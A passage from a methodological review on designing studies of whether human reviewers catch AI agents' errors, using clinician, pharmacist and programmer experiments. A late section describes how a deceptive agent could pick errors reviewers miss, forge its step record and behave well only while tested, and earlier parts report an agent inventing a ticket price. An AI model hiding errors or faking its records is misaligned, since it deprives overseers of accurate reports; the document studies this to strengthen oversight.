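Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know, including contract law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes the earlier experiment, in which 192 people each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to a model whose direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. They scored 55% alone and 71% afterwards, but would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's direct answers.

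The participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, so they corrected 37.5% of its errors. Their overall score implies that they spoiled about 18% of its correct answers. By the formula above, they needed to correct errors at more than three times the rate at which they spoiled correct answers to beat a model that is 75% accurate, but they did so at only about twice the rate. Half of the participants had also seen the model's arguments for both options. That made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall score of 73% wasn't reliably better than the 69% of those who hadn't seen the arguments.

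The main experiment gave people far more time. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online, or roughly 1,700 hours in total. With every question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Participants who also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model, scored 73%, and the others scored 74%.

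The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. One participant reported finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. The suggested points didn't help much because expert reviewers judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. The participants were lay people working on specialist questions with models that are now old. Pharmacists know their own field and could do better, but newer agents also set a higher baseline to beat.

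### Clinicians against the same baseline

Professionals working with AI have also failed to outscore the AI alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before they answered, while the others answered first, then consulted it and could revise. Two physicians who didn't know which condition an answer came from graded the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. The average score was 75% without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The AI's own average was 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. Its lead over the physicians who used it was small enough to be due to chance, and its score comes from only 30 responses.

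In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap with difficult kidney cases. Most of the 97 participants were kidney specialists.

| Experiment | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, chatting with the model | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, with online research | not comparable | 73–74% | 75% |
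| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 57.5% | 77% |

The kidney doctors fell short because they were too reluctant to change their answers. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right, they corrected themselves in only 85 of 178 cases. When their first answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in only 1 of 69 cases. The freelancers had the opposite weakness, growing more confident in the model even when it was wrong. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these two weaknesses, so a report on oversight should state separately how often people correct wrong answers after a right suggestion and how often they abandon right answers after a wrong one.

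A baseline can be too low if it comes from people who expect help, because they may not try as hard. In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group scored 25% before they saw its suggestion, against 37% in the group that never got one. The AI added 32 points to the doctors' own first scores, but its gain over the separate group was 20 points. Chance differences between the groups could explain some of this gap. Everett's team had no separate unaided group. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the 75% baseline comes from the first answers of physicians who were about to consult the AI. That figure is probably sound, because physicians in an earlier trial with the same cases had a median score of 74% without AI.

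The baseline for the agent also has to come from the output that reviewers saw. When the physicians in Everett's study answered first, the AI was supposed to analyze the case independently before considering their answers, but it evidently didn't always do so. In 48% of a sample of these cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when it had gone first. In 20 of the 72 apparent corrections in the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the model simply gave the right answer this time. Freezing the agent's work, as in the pharmacist study, avoids both problems.

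The baseline of AI working alone is likely to get harder to beat. In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues wrote in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, or physicians directing AI, on five basic cognitive tasks, according to the medical news service epocrates. If so, deferring to the agent will increasingly give the best average accuracy, and the case for human review will depend on whether reviewers catch the agent's rare but serious errors.

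### Comparing two displays

Often both the person and the agent will stay, and the practical question is how to present the agent's work. Researchers then include the agent in both conditions and vary only the display. The three Microsoft studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did this with an agent that operates a web browser. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

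In the first study, participants used the agent through its existing display, which lists its steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. Researchers therefore need to record whether a reviewer fixed an error as well as whether the reviewer saw it.

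The second study compared three types of summary of the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard those tasks were.

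The third study corrected this by balancing the tasks between the old display and a new one built around the checklist. Every participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The paper's percentages and average confidence scores imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from a drop in false alarms, from two with the old display to none with the new one. The new display would not have helped a hospital that wanted to catch more wrong answers, and the accuracy figures alone would not have shown this.

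The new display looked better when judged by speed and confidence. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Those who missed an error were more confident in their wrong answers with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The times also cover only the errors people caught, which may have differed between the displays.

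Saving time can still be the best reason to use an agent. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomized study in which teams screening cancer patients for trials were as accurate as manual review and took much less time. But *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no overall difference in time across the three studies that measured it. In the pharmacist study, the measured time should run from opening the file to the final decision, including any time spent investigating false alarms.

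### The dispute over AUC

The AUC can rank two conditions when one has both a higher catch rate and a higher false-alarm rate. Charles Metz, a leading advocate of ROC analysis, wrote in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* that it gives the most comprehensive description of diagnostic accuracy available, because it covers every combination of the two rates that a test can provide. The FDA has strongly favored the AUC for judging CAD programs.

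Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) argue in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be misleading. Ten radiologists looked for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, on CT scans of the colon from 107 patients, with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). The paper concentrates on five of the ten, chosen because they best illustrate the problem. With CAD, three of these five caught 21 or 22 percentage points more of the patients with polyps, and their false-alarm rates rose by 8 to 15 points. Yet the AUC fell for two of the three. Another radiologist had one of the largest gains in AUC with no change in catch rate.

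Much of the trouble came from the confidence scores. Radiologists gave scores only where they thought they saw a polyp, so the statisticians entered zero for all other patients. As a result, only 15% to 47% of patients, depending on the radiologist, influenced the shape of the ROC curve. The software extended the curve across false-alarm rates far higher than any the radiologists had produced. A typical radiologist working without CAD had wrongly flagged two patients. Mallett and colleagues took one radiologist's two false alarms, scored 40 and 50, and changed both scores to 70. The AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96, although more confidence in a false alarm should never increase it.

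That absurd result counts strongly against fitted curves, but less so against AUC itself. The pair-counting formula used for the stroke study fits no curve, and a higher score on a healthy patient can never raise its result. For one radiologist, it gave an AUC of 0.74, while two curve-fitting programs gave 0.92 and 0.95. The crude area calculated from yes-or-no answers also rises with CAD for all five radiologists, by 2 to 6.5 points. Researchers can avoid the missing scores by asking for a score on every case, as the stroke study did. There is also some evidence that asking for scores doesn't distort decisions. *Binary and multi-category ratings in a laboratory observer performance study* found that radiologists performed about equally well on average whether they answered yes or no or used a finer scale.

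Other objections to AUC remain. *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Halligan, Altman and Mallett, 2015) cites a study in which radiologists gave ten different explanations of "high confidence", including that the image was good and that the finding looked familiar. AUC also averages over cut-offs that nobody would use in practice, and it does not account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Its defenders reply that researchers should first establish how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones, and only then consider the consequences of errors and the frequency of disease.

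The deepest disagreement is over how to judge a change that only makes people readier to raise an alarm. Defenders of AUC say such a change isn't an improvement in judgment. Mallett and colleagues answer that patients benefit from the extra detections whatever the reason for them. Both points are fair. An oversight study should therefore report the catch rate and false-alarm rate as its main result, because they describe what people actually did. The pair-counting AUC is a useful check on whether a gain goes beyond greater willingness to flag, which a hospital could produce by sending its pharmacists a memo, for far less money than an agent. The analysis must account for the uncertainty that both reviewers and cases add to all of these measures.

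### Credit only for finding the actual error

Mallett's team counted a patient with polyps as correctly identified even if the radiologist had marked the wrong spot. That was reasonable for their purpose, since any positive scan leads to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the whole colon and would probably find the real polyp.

A flag on an agent's work often has no such follow-up. Suppose a pharmacist flags 20 of the 40 files with a hidden hazard, but in six of them objects to a harmless drug combination and misses the overdose. The catch rate is 50% if any flag counts and 35% if the pharmacist has to name the hazard. In those six cases, the doctor who gets the call would change the harmless drugs and leave the overdose in place. Counting any flag also rewards indiscriminate flagging. A pharmacist who wrongly flags 10% of the files without a hazard will probably flag about four of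 the 40 hazardous files for equally bad reasons and get credit for all four.

Pharmacists in the study should name the drug and the problem, and a grader who doesn't know the study condition should compare each answer with the known hazard. Flagging the whole file should count as a catch only if, in ordinary work, it would trigger a full review likely to find the hazard.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

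Once researchers know the two rates, they can weight them by their consequences. For example, two teams of pharmacists might check 1,000 drafts in ordinary work, of which 50 omit a real hazard. Team A is cautious about raising alarms, and Team B raises them freely. The last column shows the deference baseline.

| | Team A | Team B | Accept every draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 80% | 0% |
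| False-alarm rate | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Hazards missed (of 50) | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms (of 950) | 19 | 95 | 0 |
| Total cost if every mistake costs 1 | 39 | 105 | 50 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 419 | 295 | 1,000 |

If all mistakes count equally, Team A does best, and Team B does worse than accepting every draft unchecked. If a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, Team B does best, and both teams do far better than accepting every draft. The teams' ranking reverses when a miss counts 7.6 times as much as a false alarm, because at that weight Team A's total (20 × 7.6 + 19) equals Team B's (10 × 7.6 + 95).

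Halligan and colleagues recommend a formula called net benefit that does the same job:

net benefit = Δsensitivity + Δspecificity × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

Here Δ is the change from one condition to the other, W is the number of false alarms people would accept for one extra catch, and p is the share of cases with a hazard. Moving from Team A to Team B raises sensitivity by 0.20 and lowers specificity by 0.08. With W = 20 and p = 0.05, the net benefit is 0.20 − 0.08 × (1/20) × 19 = 0.124, and a positive result favors Team B. If only 1% of drafts omitted a hazard, the net benefit would be −0.196 and Team A would again be the better choice, even with W = 20. The value of p therefore has to come from real work rather than from the pharmacist study, where a third of the files contain hazards by design.

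The weak point is that somebody has to choose W. In a CAD study with 16 radiologists, Halligan's team chose 3 after talking to colleagues. Later research found that patients and professionals would accept 2,250 false positives to find one more colorectal cancer. One way to get a better value is to ask people how high a risk has to be before they would act. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating anyone whose risk is 5% or more means judging an untreated disease to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Pharmacists could likewise say how likely a hazard has to be before they would phone the doctor.

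A single W also treats all hazards as equally serious, even though a tenfold overdose may kill and a duplicated mild painkiller may cause no harm. Researchers can give each hidden hazard its own weight and add up the weights of the hazards the pharmacists missed. They should fix the weights before anyone sees the results, and report the ratio at which the ranking changes, so that a hospital with different priorities can draw its own conclusion.

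## Building the case set and seeding agent errors

To test whether people catch an agent's errors, researchers need to know the right answer to every case and the location of every error. The safest order is to sample real tasks, run the agent on them, establish the right answers without looking at its output, and only then collect or plant errors. Researchers who choose tasks after seeing the agent's work may favor its most striking failures, and experts who see the agent's answers before deciding on their own may adopt them.

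### Sampling tasks and running the agent

Petrick and colleagues describe a simple way to get representative cases, which is to take every suitable case over a set period from several kinds of site. For the pharmacist study, that could mean everyone admitted to the medical wards of four hospitals over two months. Each patient should supply only one file, because two files from the same patient would share many problems. The FDA reviewers also want test cases to come from different patients and sites than the data used to build the program, since a program tends to do better on material that resembles what it learned from. This rules out any files the hospital's staff used to adjust the agent's instructions.

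The researchers then run the agent on each file as the hospital would. They save every draft with a full record of the agent's steps and note the agent's version and settings. Running the agent several times on each file is worthwhile because the spare drafts are a source of natural errors.

### Establishing the right answers

In the stroke study, answers could be checked against a later scan. An agent's work often has no such follow-up, so experts have to decide what was right. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that reporting guidelines recommend the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" when labels can be uncertain, because experts make errors too.

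In the pharmacist study, three senior pharmacists who are not among the twelve reviewers could each work through every file alone. They would have plenty of time and would see what happened to the patient afterwards, such as the result of a later blood test. They would not see the agent's drafts, the reviewers' answers or one another's conclusions.

A knee X-ray experiment shows how much the choice of reference standard can matter. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 images, with and without a program that was deliberately only 70% accurate. The program was trained on labels from a public image collection, and the researchers first scored the students against labels from the same collection. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with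 the program, a gain unlikely to be due to chance.

A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images again without seeing the old labels, the program's output or one another's grades. If all three agreed on whether an image showed a healthy or an arthritic joint, their shared answer stood. They discussed the rest. They called 23 of the 50 images borderline. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the rise was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

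Most of the original gain had come from the 23 borderline images. On those, students who saw the program's output changed 116 answers to match the public label and 26 to contradict it. On the 27 clear images, the old labels gave nearly the same small gain as the new ones, so leaving out the borderline images mattered more than relabeling the rest. The panel was not clearly more reliable than the public labels. Its agreement on the five-grade scale was slight, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The result therefore depended on the reference standard, but the experiment can't show which standard was right.

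### When experts disagree

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sound and faulty answers in medicine, science and mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, with the errors marked by experts. The extended version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of handling disagreement. For surgery, a sentence counted as flawed if both reviewers objected and as ambiguous if only one did, and 479 of the 2,383 sentences were ambiguous. For law, two objections out of three were enough to count as a flaw. For programming, a university lecturer settled 32 problems on which the two annotators disagreed with each other or with the original label.

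Experts can also discuss their disagreements, as the knee panel did. One expert can then point out something the others missed, but the outcome may depend on who argues best. The knee panel sometimes gave different final grades to images that started with the same set of grades.

Dropping the ambiguous cases removes many of the hardest ones, so catch rates will probably look better than they should. How researchers treat these cases can also change which kind of mistake seems most common. When Baltay and colleagues counted borderline knees as healthy, 247 of the 354 times that students went along with a wrong program were false alarms. When they counted the same knees as arthritic, students went along with a wrong program 533 times, and every one was a missed case of disease. Researchers can use the clear cases for the main analysis and then repeat it with the ambiguous ones counted each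 way. If the conclusion changes, they should report that.

### Keeping the agent out of the reference standard

Giving the experts the agent's draft to correct can inflate the agent's score, even if it saves time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 people recruited online, who sorted quotations into themes such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Some annotators worked alone and others saw suggestions from a language model. A label counted only if at least three of five annotators agreed on it. The model was then scored against each set of labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people had made alone and 0.79 against those made with its own suggestions, although its answers were the same both times.

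Agreement among annotators does not protect against this. All five annotators endorsed only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, but up to 38% when they saw its suggestions. The themes were open to interpretation and the annotators were not specialists, so experts on a more factual task may be harder to sway.

The medical part of FindTheFlaws suggests that experts can still be swayed by a model's answers. Clinicians checked GPT-4's answers to 319 exam questions, chosen so that 80% of the answers were wrong according to the official key. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of the first 149 questions. The team then told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. On the remaining questions, this clinician's agreement with the model fell to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. Agreement did not change for the other clinicians, who divided the second opinions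 among themselves. The warning may not explain the whole shift, because the later questions were different.

Olayinka's study of breast-cancer images compared five readers' labels with the output of an AI program. The readers labeled the same cell nuclei with and without suggestions from a different algorithm. In about 20% of the paired labels, a reader agreed with the program under one condition but not the other. These changes canceled out, so overall agreement stayed at 55%, which shows that a steady average can hide many changed labels. Because the program had not made the suggestions, the steady agreement also fits the idea that AI-assisted labels mainly favor the AI that assisted.

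Experts who never see the agent's work may instead overlook real problems that the agent found. *PROBE* (2026), a study of coding agents that search software for bugs, scored the agents against a list of bugs that maintainers later fixed. Only about 7% of the agents' reports matched the list, although *PROBE* considers 85% of all the reports valid. The agents tended to find logical errors that made results subtly wrong, while the maintainers more often fixed visible failures and mismatches with the documentation.

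In the pharmacist study, a pharmacist who spotted a real hazard that the panel had missed would be marked down for a false alarm. The panel should therefore make its own list first, then judge any extra problems that the agent or the pharmacists raised, without knowing who raised them. It should also recheck a random sample of files on which everyone agreed. Otherwise it can correct only the mistakes that counted against the agent or the pharmacists, and will miss any that they shared with the panel.

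### Three sources of errors

With the right answers settled, researchers can collect the agent's own errors, edit its output by hand or instruct an agent to make mistakes.

| Source | Strengths | Weaknesses and giveaways |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors from repeated runs | The kinds of error are the agent's own, and its record of steps is genuine | Rare and slow to collect; bunched in a few hard cases; some turn out to be mistakes in the reference standard |
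| Hand-edited output | Researchers control the type, severity and place of each error | The edit may not fit the record of steps, the numbering or the style |
| An agent instructed to err | Cheap and plentiful, in the agent's own style | A narrow range of errors; the record may contain the instruction |

Natural errors are the most convincing, but a good agent makes few of them. Suppose the panel finds a serious hazard in 150 files and the agent omits a hazard in 3% of its runs on them. Ten runs on each file would give 1,500 drafts and about 45 omissions. Finding the omissions would be fairly quick, since the panel has already listed the hazards. But they might come from only 15 difficult files, which would yield only 15 cases because each file can serve as only one.

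Some apparent agent errors are really mistakes in the reference standard. If the agent and the panel are each wrong on 2% of files, and rarely on the same ones, the panel is wrong in half of their disagreements. That share grows as the agent improves. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the 319 exam questions as unreliable because neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors in 6% to 21% of the examples in existing datasets. When language models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two-thirds of the time. A new expert should therefore confirm every natural error before it enters the study.

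Hand editing lets researchers place exactly the error they need. For the pharmacists, this usually means deleting a correct warning from the draft and leaving the patient's file unchanged. More elaborate errors take more work. For the science part of FindTheFlaws, GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions to 198 graduate-level questions. Specialists, most with doctorates, then edited 165 of the drafts, trying to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet.

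Even a simple deletion can leave traces. The draft might still refer to six problems but list only five. Worse, the agent's record might show that it looked up the kidney test and calculated that the dose was four times too high, a problem the final list omits. A pharmacist who reads the record would easily catch that hazard, but when an agent misses a hazard on its own, its record often contains nothing about it. To avoid this, researchers can change an early step, such as the kidney result the agent copied into its notes, and let the agent continue from there so that the later steps and the draft follow from the mistake. They should also make harmless edits to some sound drafts so that signs of editing don't reveal which drafts contain errors.

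Instructing an agent to err takes less work. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses typical instructions. The agent must insert a realistic, localized bug in the style of the surrounding code without changing the tests, and the bug must make a specified test fail. This guarantees that the error is real, but also that an existing test exposes it. An oversight study needs some errors that pass the usual checks, so researchers have to confirm those errors with a test that the reviewers don't have.

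People have to check these errors as well. For its mathematics part, FindTheFlaws used GPT-4 to corrupt the worked solutions to 187 questions. Only 95 passed manual review, partly because some inserted errors were unreasonable and some original solutions were faulty or too brief to verify. An agent told to make a mistake may also discuss in its record where to hide it, and researchers have to remove those passages without leaving a gap.

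Deliberate errors can also differ in kind from accidental ones. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 inserted on instruction with bugs it caused by accident while adding new features to software. Most of the deliberate bugs involved faulty bookkeeping or mishandled copies of data. The accidental ones were more varied and closer to the mix found in real software. The same model later fixed 55% of the deliberate bugs and 41% of the accidental ones. GPT-5 showed a similar gap, but the weaker GPT-4o did slightly better on the accidental bugs.

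The changes that caused the accidental bugs added 416 lines of code on average, compared with 36 in a collection of human-written changes, and this size may explain some of the difficulty. The repair rates are also for AI models, not human reviewers. Even so, giving an agent a harder version of its normal job and keeping its unplanned mistakes is a sensible compromise when natural errors are too rare.

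### Checking that seeded errors look real

Before the study begins, researchers can test whether their seeded errors are distinguishable from natural ones. They mix 40 of each and show them, with the agent's full record, to several pharmacists who have no other part in the study. The pharmacists know that half the errors are seeded, and they rate each one on a scale from "certainly natural" to "certainly seeded". The pair-counting AUC then measures how well each pharmacist separates the two kinds. The researchers want a value near 0.5, while 0.8 would mean that some cue reveals which errors are seeded.

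With 40 seeded and 40 natural errors, a single expert's AUC has a margin of error of about 0.13 around 0.5, so even an AUC of exactly 0.5 can't rule out a modest giveaway. With only ten natural errors, the margin grows to about 0.20. The experts should also explain their ratings (for example, "the numbering skips from 3 to 5") so that researchers know what to fix. A new group of experts should judge the corrected set.

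Seeded errors can pass this test and still be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. For example, two missing overdose warnings may look equally authentic to someone who already knows about both, but a busy pharmacist may notice one much more easily than the other.

### Planning the mix of errors

Pharmacists would catch most of the errors in a set of 40 obvious overdoses, and the hospital would learn very little. Researchers can plan a broader set with a grid of error type, severity and visibility. In the pharmacist study, a severe hazard is one that could kill or permanently harm the patient. A hazard is in plain sight if the pharmacist can find it on a single page of the file, and buried if they have to combine facts from different places.

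| Hazard missing from the draft | Severe, in plain sight | Severe, buried | Moderate, in plain sight | Moderate, buried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose too high for the patient's kidneys | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Dangerous drug combination | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Essential medicine left out | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 40 |

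Each cell has too few hazards to give a useful catch rate, but researchers can compare the 23 severe hazards with the 17 moderate ones, or the 19 in plain sight with the 21 buried ones. The panel should assign each hazard to its cell before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the panel will be tempted to call a hazard "buried" because many pharmacists missed it.

The overall catch rate depends on the mix of buried hazards and those in plain sight. If the pharmacists catch 80% of the hazards in plain sight and 40% of the buried ones, they catch 59% of this set. If four out of five of the agent's natural omissions are buried, the same pharmacists would catch only 48% of those. Researchers can estimate the natural mix from the repeated runs and use it to reweight the result. They decide separately how many of the study's files should contain an error.

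### What programmers missed in "Looks Fine to Me"

Dissanayake and colleagues varied the visibility of errors in their experiment with 36 programmers. Of each participant's six tasks, two had correct code, two had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and two had a visible defect that the checks caught and a comment pointed out. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could run the code on their own examples.

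Participants readily noticed the visible defects, which they had to fix before they could move on. Results for the silent defects varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
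| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first status report, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest one made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different after sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

All six defects are small logic errors, and the researchers had not learned from their pilot how much the defects differed in difficulty. A study that seeds errors therefore needs a pilot with enough people to estimate a catch rate for each error.

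In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Time was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. This doesn't prove slower checking would help, because repairing a defect also takes time. Skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

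Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 attempts, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 attempts and misread it in five of those. They understood the evidence in the other 30 and fixed the defect in 26. Two more fixes came from general checking or reading the code. A hospital can use an oversight study that records these steps to learn whether its staff need better evidence or more help interpreting it.

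The participants also improved during the experiment. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them the results of their first three solutions. They checked about as often in both rounds but recognized the defect far more often in the second. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped, and the design can't separate its effect from that of the feedback. Researchers should withhold feedback until the end unless they want to study its effect, because it warns participants that the remaining cases may contain defects.

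A visible defect may also make people more watchful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Even so, the possibility is a good reason to vary the order of faulty and sound cases between reviewers.

### Estimating how many errors remain

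Software testers have used seeded errors since the 1970s to estimate how many natural errors are left in a program. Someone plants a known number of errors, and testers who don't know where they are search the program. If the testers find 26 of 40 planted errors, they have found 65% of them. Assume that they have also found 65% of the natural errors. If they have found 13 natural ones, then

natural errors in total ≈ natural errors found × (seeded errors planted ÷ seeded errors found) = 13 × 40/26 = 20

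and about seven are still in the program. The estimate is rough even if the assumption holds. Finding 26 of 40 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 78%, which would put the total between 17 and 26.

The method depends on natural errors being as easy to find as seeded ones. If they are half as easy to find, the testers have found 32.5% of them, so there are 40 in total and 27 remain. If researchers used this method in the pharmacist study to estimate how many hazards the expert panel overlooked, the estimate would be too low, because a hazard that three experts missed is almost certainly harder to find than the ones they listed.

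Natural and planted errors can differ greatly. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 programming students whose AI assistant sometimes wrote faulty code on its own. When the assistant's code was correct, the system usually planted a small bug in it. When students first encountered a bug in a task, their next step succeeded 51% of the time if the bug was natural and 90% if it was planted. Students who edited the code by hand typically changed 24 characters for a natural bug and four for a planted one.

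If the software testers had the same relative difficulty with natural errors, the 13 they found would imply about 35 natural errors instead of 20. The classroom figures aren't a sound basis for an actual correction, though, because the students already knew from failed tests that the code was wrong, so the study measured repair more than detection. Pădurean and colleagues also warn against concluding that the source of a bug caused the difference. The system planted bugs only after a student's request had produced correct code, whereas natural bugs often came from an unclear request.

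How researchers seed errors also matters. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) compared three automatic methods and found that bugs from one of them were harder for a person to label than bugs from the other two.

Even matching the average difficulty would not be enough. Suppose a program contains 20 natural errors that testers find 65% of the time and 30 more that they cannot find. They would find 13, and the formula would still estimate 20 errors when there are 50. The estimate covers only natural errors that resemble the seeded ones.

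### Errors that an agent hides on purpose

The errors discussed so far do not depend on who is checking. An agent that deliberately hid its errors could choose the kinds its reviewers are least likely to catch, so their worst catch rate would matter more than their average. The programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects overall, but if an agent had always made mistakes like the one in the class schedule, they might have fixed closer to 8%. A deceptive agent could also write a false record of steps to match its answer, which would remove the inconsistencies that help people notice ordinary mistakes. If it could recognize a test, it might behave well until the test was over.

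Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their collection may differ from those a deceptive model would make. Researchers can approximate such errors more closely by giving a skilled team, or another AI model, the goal of getting errors past the reviewers and letting it learn from each attempt. Recchia's group cites an earlier experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong but convincing solutions to grade-school math problems. A high score against such an opponent would give a hospital better evidence that its pharmacists can catch deliberate errors than a high score on accidental ones. But the result would apply only to opponents no better at hiding errors than the one in the test.

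## Deciding how often the agent should be wrong

In the invented pharmacist study, the agent's draft hides a hazard in one file out of three. No hospital would keep using an agent with that error rate. But if only one draft in 100 hid a hazard, the researchers would need 4,000 files to get 40 hidden hazards, and every pharmacist would have to judge each file twice. The table shows the time required at five minutes a file. It assumes that the pharmacists catch 55% of the hidden hazards and wrongly flag 10% of the sound files whatever the agent's error rate, which is doubtful.

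| Drafts that hide a hazard | Files needed for 40 hazards | Hours per pharmacist | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 120 | 20 | 22 | 8 | 73% |
| 1 in 10 | 400 | 67 | 22 | 36 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,000 | 667 | 22 | 396 | 5% |

At the realistic rate, each pharmacist would spend about four months of full-time work on the study. A flag would also mean something quite different. If p is the share of files with a hidden hazard, then

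share of flags that are right = (p × catch rate) / (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

When a third of the files are faulty, a pharmacist who phones the doctor about a suspected fault is right 73% of the time. When only one file in 100 is faulty, the same pharmacist with the same skill is right 5% of the time, because there are far more sound files to flag by mistake. A pharmacist who is wrong that often will probably start making fewer calls.

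Enrichment is the usual solution, and the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of CAD programs, permits it. But people may behave differently when they see many faulty cases, an effect the guidance calls context bias.

The FDA also advises against choosing cases according to how the program performed on them. An oversight study has to ignore that advice because it needs cases in which the agent failed. Pharmacists who keep finding errors in the drafts may then trust the agent less than they would on the ward, and the study would underestimate how often the agent misleads people. Experiments on automation bias have the same problem. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, gave radiologists 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases.

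### Why people miss rare faults

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 with experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. When targets appear in a tenth of the displays or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The effect appears even when people have unlimited time to look.

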